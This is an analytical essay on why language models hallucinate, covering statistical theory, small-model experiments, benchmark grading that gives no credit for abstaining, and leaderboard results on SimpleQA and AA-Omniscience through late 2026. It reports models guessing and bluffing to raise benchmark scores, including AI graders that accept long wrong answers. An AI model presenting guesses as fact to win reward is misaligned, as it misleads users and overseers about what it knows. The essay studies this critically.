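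Invented titles of academic works are harder to explain by the singleton rate. Authors list their papers on CVs, web pages and publication servers, so few titles should be singletons, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles alongside everything else. The singleton rate is therefore only a minimum for the hallucination rate, and a model can hallucinate much more often for other reasons.

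Critics who blame the architecture, the internal design of these networks, have a point about errors involving letters and references. A database of titles is more reliable than a neural network trained on them. Design faults were even plainer in the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the previous two. After "out of", they had no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues show that on an equal mix of sentences about "she" and "he", any trigram model must be wrong at least half of the time, regardless of its training data.

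But the architecture can't be the whole explanation. The theorems about one-off facts don't depend on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would apply equally to any replacement that learned to match the same text. Another common suggestion is that writing one word at a time leads a model to start sentences it can't truthfully finish, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". Kalai and Vempala accept that this may happen in practice, because a transformer can do only so much computation per word, but they argue that it isn't a statistical cause of hallucination. Any way of writing whole documents, they point out, can be expressed as choosing one word after another.

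A critic of the architecture could answer that a system with a separate store of facts would detect that it had no entry for Kalai's birthday and could then abstain. Abstaining would help because it departs from the training text, but developers can train a transformer to abstain too. The theorems do not address whether a new design would do so more reliably, which is an empirical question.

### Testing the theory on small models

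Measuring this kind of calibration in a commercial model is impractical because people can word the same fact in countless ways. Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built small worlds in which they knew every fact. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it.

Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on film records from the IMDb database. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and each model was trained on 10,000 records. The researchers set the singleton rate by controlling how often each record was repeated. They then had each model generate 10,000 records and counted the false ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

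The effect is in the direction the theory predicts. Its size is harder to interpret, since a singleton rate of 100% produced only half as much hallucination. That is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied greatly between models, so they used the inequality as a guide and did not test it strictly.

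They then fine-tuned four transformer models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The training sets had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer one-off facts again hallucinated less, and also learned faster.

The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less by becoming miscalibrated in the right way. To test this, Miao and Kearns held the singleton rate fixed at 27.65% and, late in training, showed the smallest T5 model a random 5% of its training examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. When they asked the model for facts directly, its accuracy stayed about the same, although a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

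This second finding is less robust. The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucination by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is. Repeating examples both early and late had little or no effect on any of the four models. Miao and Kearns therefore provide good evidence that one-off facts lead to hallucination in small models, but much weaker evidence that repetition is a practical remedy. They also fine-tuned existing models on uniform, artificial biographies, while the theorems are about pretraining.

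Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it writes about them more often and produces fewer facts it has barely learned. They acknowledge the risk that the model will bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

### Hallucination and breadth

A model that writes only "I am a language model" never hallucinates. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses this example to introduce a trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and being able to say everything that is true.

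Kalavasis and colleagues represent the truth as an unknown infinite set of valid strings. The model is given a list of candidate sets that includes the true one, and it learns from examples drawn from the true set. It is *consistent* if, after enough examples, it produces only valid strings that it has not already seen. It has *breadth* if, after enough examples, it can produce every such string. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that consistency alone is always achievable, but their method gave up more and more of the valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most lists of candidates, no model in a large class that includes next-word predictors can have both properties.

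Hallucination is hard to avoid mainly because valid examples don't show a model which other strings are invalid. A string missing from the training data may be true or false. A model that accepts too many such strings will hallucinate, and one that rejects too many will produce a narrower range of valid output.

The result holds even with unlimited training data, but its strict definition of consistency weakens it by forbidding any chance of an invalid string. A model that produced one falsehood in a trillion responses would count as inconsistent, just like a model that produced one in every two. Kalai and Vempala say of such results that hallucination with a small enough probability is rare, so what matters is the rate.

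Later work has begun to quantify hallucination. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of hallucination rate and breadth, some collections of languages allow that combination but nothing stricter. For certain collections, tolerating more hallucination does not increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that a model can minimise hallucination but needs a little of it to achieve breadth. These results are about abstract sets of strings, and nobody has used them to calculate a minimum hallucination rate for an actual chatbot.

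Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that a model can achieve both consistency and breadth, for any list of candidates that can be numbered one by one, if its training data includes invalid strings labelled as invalid along with the valid ones. Pretraining text carries no such labels, but human feedback during post-training does, so their impossibility theorem is partly an argument for post-training.

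### Can every model be wrong about something?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. Its proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The argument starts with a numbered list of all possible questions and a numbered list of models, such as all those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, which include every current language model. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from every earlier model's answer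 to it, every model is wrong about infinitely many.

The argument is valid, but it defines the truth by reference to the models' answers. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match, but that does not mean the model must fail on the questions people ask about law or medicine. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they offer ranking items as a more realistic case. Even so, their result does not show how often a model will be wrong about the real world.

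A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely in use, because those inputs can be a vanishingly small share of the questions users ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves an even stronger version of the result, in which there is a single set of acceptable answers against which every model fails on infinitely many inputs. As its title indicates, the paper also holds that these failures can be too rare to matter.

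The more basic problem is how these proofs treat abstention. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) explicitly counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task, using the example of a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating. Yet refusing seems the most sensible response to that request, and a refusal is not a falsehood. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses a similar diagonal argument to call hallucination inevitable for any system that works in open-ended domains. The argument supports only the claim that no system can answer every possible question correctly, and a system can abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

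### Assistants that abstain

Neither Kalai and Vempala, despite their paper's title, nor Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system does not contradict Theorem 1, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text, so δ is large.

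The reply is correct, but the system is extremely limited. A useful assistant has to answer questions that nobody listed in advance, and it will often be unsure whether it knows the answer. The example proves that a system can avoid hallucination by abstaining often enough, but it does not show how many correct answers a general assistant would have to withhold.

The theorems also leave open whether the chatbots that people use must hallucinate. Developers release models after post-training, which no longer rewards them only for matching text, so δ need not stay small. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where the training text would have contained an answer. But a large δ removes the guarantee of errors without ruling them out, since a model can depart from its training text either by abstaining more or by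 inventing facts more often than people do.

The theory therefore explains well why models begin post-training with a tendency to invent obscure facts. It cannot explain why the tendency persists in finished products, since post-training could in principle remove it. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how the industry grades models.

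## The view that grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues think language models keep hallucinating after post-training for much the same reason that students guess on exams where a blank answer earns no marks. Most tests of these models give credit only for correct answers, so a model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. Developers who keep the higher-scoring model will end up with the one that guesses.

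People take exams too, but outside school they learn to say "I don't know", because someone who invents birthdays in conversation soon looks foolish. Developers judge models mainly by exam-like tests, so models are always in what the preprint calls "test-taking" mode.

The argument depends on test scores influencing the models companies release. That influence is much harder to establish than the tests' scoring rules, which are easy to check.

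### Why a guess beats an abstention

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday, which the model doesn't know. One of the 365 dates must be right, so the model's probability for at least one of them must be above zero. Guessing that date earns more than zero points on average, while abstaining always earns zero.

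Kalai and colleagues prove that the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question with a finite number of plausible responses, as long as the grader would mark at least one of them correct. This holds whatever the model believes about which response is correct. If a question asks for a date and all 365 seem equally likely, a guess is worth an average of 1/365 of a point. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed could expect about 10 correct answers and 3,640 wrong ones. It would score about 10 points, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

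The proof also covers models that can search the web, since guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing. This kind of grading also rewards false precision. If a model knows only that someone was born in autumn, a grader looking for a date would give it no credit for saying so, but a guess of "30 September" might be right.

To show how this affects rankings, the preprint compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A signals when it is uncertain and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses instead, and it scores higher than Model A on every binary test.

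The size of B's advantage depends on the test. Suppose both models are unsure about 20 questions out of 100. Blind guessing gains B about 5 points if these are multiple-choice questions with four options, but only about 0.05 points if they are questions about people's birthdays. The incentive to guess is strong where a guess has a decent chance of success and very weak for the obscure facts that models are most prone to invent.

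### Penalties for wrong answers

A test can remove the incentive by deducting points for errors. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right and *L* the error penalty. Answering earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *L* points with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining earns 0. The model should therefore answer only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which rearranges to:

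p > L / (1 + L)

The right choice for a model that is 30% sure of its answer then depends on the penalty:

| Error penalty L | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score from answering when 30% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

For this model the switch comes at a penalty of 3/7, or about 0.43 points. At *L* = 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

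A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *L*/(1 + *L*), the threshold stays the same. With *L* = 3, for example, abstaining earns 0.75, which is worth more than a 30% chance of 1 point. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Exam boards have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, American mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. In 2026, Anthropic used a net score that sets *L* at 1.

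However, no single penalty suits every question. Horokh and Rizzo point out that a wrong birthday usually does no harm, but could do serious harm if a hospital needed the date to confirm a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they do not quantify the differences.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. They call a question open-rubric if it makes clear to the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions. It might end by stating that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this proposal, an ordinary accuracy test would instead tell the model to make its best guess.

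Stating the penalty allows a fair comparison of models. When the penalty is hidden, a high one favours cautious models and a low one favours bold models, so no imperfect model can be best at every penalty. When it is stated, one model can adjust to each penalty and be best at all of them. Developers can also test whether a model abstains more as the penalty rises. The preprint's term for this is behavioural calibration, and it does not require the model to express its confidence as a percentage.

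The weakness of open rubrics, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users hardly ever mention a penalty. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt describes the scoring but still invent facts in ordinary conversation. High scores under open rubrics would show that a model can control its guessing, but developers would still need to test what it does when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty.

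### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single benchmarks with their own rankings. The four leaderboards use ten benchmarks in total.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores answers | Credit for "I don't know" |
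|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | AI grader, 10-point scale | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
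| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Whether the repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the known answer | None |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could easily score lower than an answer containing hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also rely on AI graders, which sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems, so a bluff can earn full marks.

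Some tests outside the headline rankings are exceptions. The Bias Benchmark for QA, one of hundreds of tests in the HELM collection, has many questions where "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks which one planted the bomb.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question correctly while stating 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

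Researchers have built tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help much. They contrast hallucination with some models' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test could be enough to end that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. Declining to answer does lower those scores, so a model that improved on a hallucination benchmark could fall in most of the rankings that people look at. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which they cite, found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

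The survey shows that binary grading was the norm on these leaderboards in 2025, though the sample is small and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. More importantly, most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, mathematics, coding or following instructions rather than memory for obscure facts. A model that always picks an option on a multiple-choice test, or always submits a software repair, will not necessarily invent a stranger's birthday. The incentive argument holds only if the habit of guessing spreads from tests where it raises the score substantially to questions where it barely raises it. That could well happen, but a survey of scoring rules can't show that it does.

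### Told to guess, GPT-5-mini looks like o4-mini

SimpleQA consists of questions about the kind of fact that models do invent. The earlier comparison of two small OpenAI models on this test used OpenAI's own figures. Kalai and colleagues ran the test again for the *Nature* paper. They first gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini only the questions, then added an open rubric with no penalty and an instruction to make their best guess.

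| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, so it would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard despite making almost four times as many errors. A penalty of only a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order, with GPT-5-mini scoring 13.9 out of 100 and o4-mini scoring 12.9.

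When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 76.7% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, up from 20.8% and almost exactly the same as o4-mini. Its accuracy also rose, to slightly above o4-mini's. The instruction did not change GPT-5-mini's knowledge, so the two models have about the same knowledge of the facts SimpleQA tests. The large difference in their errors without the instruction comes from how readily they answer when an answer is uncertain.

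GPT-5-mini's abstentions also seem to have been well placed. It got about 43% of the questions it chose to answer right. Telling it to guess cut abstentions by 61.7 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the questions it had previously declined right.

The result leaves open whether GPT-5-mini was also better than o4-mini at identifying questions it would get wrong. To find out, researchers would need to tell o4-mini that errors carry a heavy penalty and check whether it then abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. The published figures for the two small models don't include that test. They also don't show what OpenAI changed in training to make GPT-5-mini more cautious.

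### A consistency check on four larger models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring could discourage developers from adopting a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The technique was a consistency check. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood; otherwise, the response became "I don't know". The idea is that a model making up a date will probably make up a different one the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

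The researchers ran the test with the questions alone and again with the scoring rules stated, using the version that gives partial credit for abstaining. When the stated rules counted only correct answers, abstaining would have been pointless, so the model chose the better of its two answers. In the table, each arrow points from the score without the check to the score with it. Net score is the case *L* = 1.

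| Model | Accuracy, question only | Net score, question only | Accuracy, rules stated | Net score, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the questions alone, the check lowered every model's accuracy, but it lowered errors much more. The error rate, which is accuracy minus net score, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. Many users would welcome that trade, but a developer judged on accuracy would see it only as a loss.

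With the rules stated, the check improved every score in the table. Accuracy rose by only one or two points, because in that condition the check no longer made the model abstain but gave it a second attempt and a choice between the two. The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even without an open rubric. The open rubric lets the same model do well on both measures, by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when they do.

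Stating the rules raised net scores even without the check, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4 and from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, with no retraining. These models could evidently avoid some of their errors when given an incentive to.

At penalties of *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though the prompt had in effect told it to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. At *L* = 9, fewer than 90% were right. Stating the penalty did not fix the models' overconfidence. The check raised these scores too.

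The experiment does not fairly compare the four companies' models, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not try to equalise cost. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, a guide to running the experiment's code, lists charges of $154 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $950 for Grok 4. It also lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-5 row. Either way, each comparison of a model with and without the check is still valid.

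### Do benchmark scores shape the models?

The optimality result follows almost directly from its assumption. If abstaining earns no points and some guess might earn some, guessing must be better, and the preprint calls the proof trivial. The consistency-check experiment changed the prompts and the answering procedure without training any model. It shows that accuracy scores would penalise a developer for adopting one useful technique. Neither result shows that such scores made any model hallucinate.

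Binary grading could affect a model in two ways. Developers might use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, or they might train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. OpenAI's article makes the milder claim that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess. According to the summary of a talk by Santosh Vempala, Kalai's co-author at Georgia Tech, post-training makes hallucination worse by penalising "I don't know" as much as an error.

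The difference affects who has to act. A company can't change other people's leaderboards by itself, but it sets the rewards in its own training and could start giving credit for abstaining immediately.

Some evidence suggests that companies care about these scores. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results for many of the same tests. They also cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 for using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which SimpleQA's designers did not intend. These examples show that companies advertise accuracy, but not that they choose training methods to raise it or that models abstain less as a result. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms, but do not test this.

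Their own data also contain evidence against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and publicised GPT-5-mini's lower error rate. Claude Opus 4.5 was 9 points more accurate when told to guess, so Anthropic had released a model that by default scored lower than it could have.

Models from different companies also differ greatly in how often they abstain. Given only the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about half of those it failed to answer correctly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only a few percent of its own failures. Since all the large developers face the same public leaderboards, each company's own choices must matter a great deal.

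Even when a benchmark penalizes errors, a model that answers enough questions correctly can rank first while still guessing often. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each error. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points despite a high hallucination rate, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy.

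Binary grading may preserve guessing more than it teaches it. Pretraining already gives models a tendency to supply a date whether or not they know it. A binary reward would rarely strengthen a blind guess at a birthday, which would be right only once in 365 attempts, but it would never strengthen an abstention, which earns nothing. The tendency to guess would survive because nothing in training opposed it. This weaker account fits the theory and the SimpleQA results, and it doesn't require developers to have pushed their models to make up answers.

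Post-training can also encourage hallucination in ways unrelated to how abstention is scored. Gekhman and colleagues, cited in the preprint, found that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. Changing the leaderboards would not obviously prevent that increase. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under rewards that treat abstention differently.

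Three of the four people who wrote the paper, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, worked at OpenAI, although Zhang has since moved to Isara Laboratories. They are better placed than most outsiders to know how developers use benchmark scores, so their account deserves some weight as testimony. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because it blames hallucination on tests the whole field uses, and its main example shows a newer OpenAI model behaving better than an older one.

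### Human raters

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* holds that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, a model could learn to present guesses as certain even if every benchmark penalised errors.

Raters can create a stronger incentive than binary grading does, because a binary grader with an answer key gives a wrong answer nothing, whereas a rater who doesn't notice the mistake may treat it as correct. Suppose raters catch a fraction *q* of wrong answers and deduct *L* points for each one, but give the rest 1 point. A guess that is almost certainly wrong then has an expected reward of:

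(1 − q) − q × L

This is positive whenever *q* is less than 1/(1 + *L*). Raters will reward invention over an abstention worth 0 if they catch fewer than half of the errors when *L* = 1, or fewer than a quarter when *L* = 3. Even raters who strongly dislike errors can train a model to make things up if they rarely check. Zhou and colleagues found that people often accepted models' wrong answers as right, which suggests that low values of *q* are realistic for some tasks.

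The comparison of LLaMA and BLOOM models with and without post-training is better evidence than the benchmark survey that post-training can encourage guessing. But it can't show how much of the effect comes from raters, from benchmark scores, or from the examples the developers chose.

Human feedback has also reduced some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues credit human and AI feedback methods with making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Human feedback could still reward obscure falsehoods while discouraging well-known ones, because raters are more likely to spot the well-known ones. Many will recognise that it is a superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, but few will know a stranger's birthday or look it up.

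If raters have the greater influence, rewriting the leaderboards will achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope. Developers would also have to give raters the time and sources to check answers, or tell them to prefer an honest "I don't know" to a claim they can't verify.

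## Whether hallucination has fallen as models have improved

Leading models now answer a much smaller share of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly than leading models did in late 2025. They answer more questions correctly, and some have also become more likely to abstain when they can't. These two changes mostly happened at different times, and only the first follows directly from greater capability.

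In Jackson and colleagues' launch results from November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8, and xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best accuracy, 39%. By early September 2026, the group's leaderboard at Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra with a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67%.

The leaderboard's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5 did not answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. When only accuracy and net score are available, subtracting net score from accuracy gives the same figure.

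| Developer and model | Results from | Accuracy | Errors per question | Errors per missed question | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | ~35% | ~33% | 51% | ~2 |
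| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | 50% | 45% | 89% | 5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | ~58% | ~39% | 92% | ~19 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | ~62% | ~19% | 51% | ~43 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | 43% | 33% | 58% | 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
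| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |

Few models have all four figures published, so many entries are calculated from rounded numbers. Most of those could be off by about a point, and errors per missed question by as much as four. Entries marked with a tilde also depend on an assumption. GPT-5.1 came second at launch, so its net score was between zero and 4.8, and the table uses the midpoint. Astra's net score at its maximum effort setting was at most 43, because that setting was not among the top three, and the table assumes it was close to 43. If it was 40, Astra was wrong on about 20% of questions instead of 19%.

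Three rows come from minor outlets that repeat Artificial Analysis's charts. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are from Mr Branding's marketing blog post *Hallucination Metrics Expose Deep Reliability Risks in Current AI Assistant Deployments* (2025). The post's other figures match the original paper wherever the two overlap. The GPT-5.4 row is from AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 shows 50% knowledge accuracy but 89% hallucination rate*.

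The table shows why the headline rate is a poor guide to the trend. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 it rose from 81% to 86%, but the share of questions answered wrongly fell by about a quarter, from 49% to 37%. GPT-5.5 missed far fewer questions (43% instead of 61%), though it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of those it missed.

Large values of this rate are also easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for a model it described as the most accurate tested. If the model had got half of the questions right, for example, it would have been wrong on about 46% of all the questions, not 91%.

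### How far to trust the trend

Scores on a fixed test can rise for reasons that have little to do with reliability, such as newer models having more recent training data. That advantage is probably small here, because Jackson and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first available in 2025. Nearly all of the answers were therefore public well before the first models were tested.

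Developers might also have trained on the questions. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original 6,000 and kept the rest private, so a model that had memorised the public ones should do better on them. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. The scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and on average models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions. This rules out widespread memorisation of the published answers. Developers could still have trained on other questions of the same style, but a model that learned the underlying facts that way would know them.

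Question selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the rise in accuracy. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. A test built this way contains a disproportionate number of facts that the models of 2025 happened not to know. A new model that knew just as much but had different gaps would score better. This probably accounts for some of the rise from 39% to 67%, but it could hardly account for all of it.

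Small differences between scores from different dates mean little. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for accuracy and 13 for net score in the early reports, but 56% and 16 in the March 2026 figures. Jackson and colleagues found almost no variation when they ran the same models ten times, so either the evaluation or the model probably changed between the two dates.

Version 1.1 is harder and has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. On this version, Claude Fable 5.1 gained three points of net score, unlike most models, and Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.1 by eight points.

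### More knowledge, then more abstention

A model can give wrong answers to fewer questions by answering more of them correctly or by declining to answer a larger share of the rest. Google's models improved in one of these ways and then in the other.

Jackson and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third on accuracy when the benchmark launched, so it got at most 39% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 89% of the questions it did not get right, which means it answered at least 54% of all questions wrongly. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54%. Its rate of wrong answers on the remaining questions was 88%, and The Decoder reported no improvement over the older model on this measure. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell by at least 13 points, entirely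 because the new model knew more, as the capability view predicts.

The next step, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed the reverse pattern. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed their accuracy at 56% and 55%, with net scores of 16 and 33. Errors therefore fell from about 40 to 22 per 100 questions while accuracy stayed flat. The headline rate fell from 88% to roughly 49%, which agrees with the reported drop of 38 points, allowing for rounding. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by withholding about 18 more wrong answers per 100 questions, not by answering more questions correctly.

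Gemini 4 Carbon went further in the same direction. It had the highest net score on version 1.1 in November 2026, at 54, and gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it did not get right. Those figures imply that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and just under 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same generation, had the lowest such rate of any model listed, 4%, but it was not in the top three on net score, so its accuracy was at most about 49%. Argon answered between 2% and 4% of all questions wrongly. Carbon made slightly more errors than Argon but gave at least ten more correct answers per 100 questions.

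False answers declined less steadily across OpenAI's models. GPT-5.1, tested at its high reasoning setting in November 2025, was wrong on about a third of the questions, a large improvement on GPT-5. GPT-5.4 answered many more questions correctly but was wrong on about 45%. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better. All three later models gave more correct answers than GPT-5.1 but also more false ones, which should not happen if hallucination simply declines with capability.

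The rate depends on the setting as well as the model. Mr Branding's list gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 51% with the high setting and 89% without it. A table that used the 89% figure would show OpenAI's rate as roughly constant until Astra.

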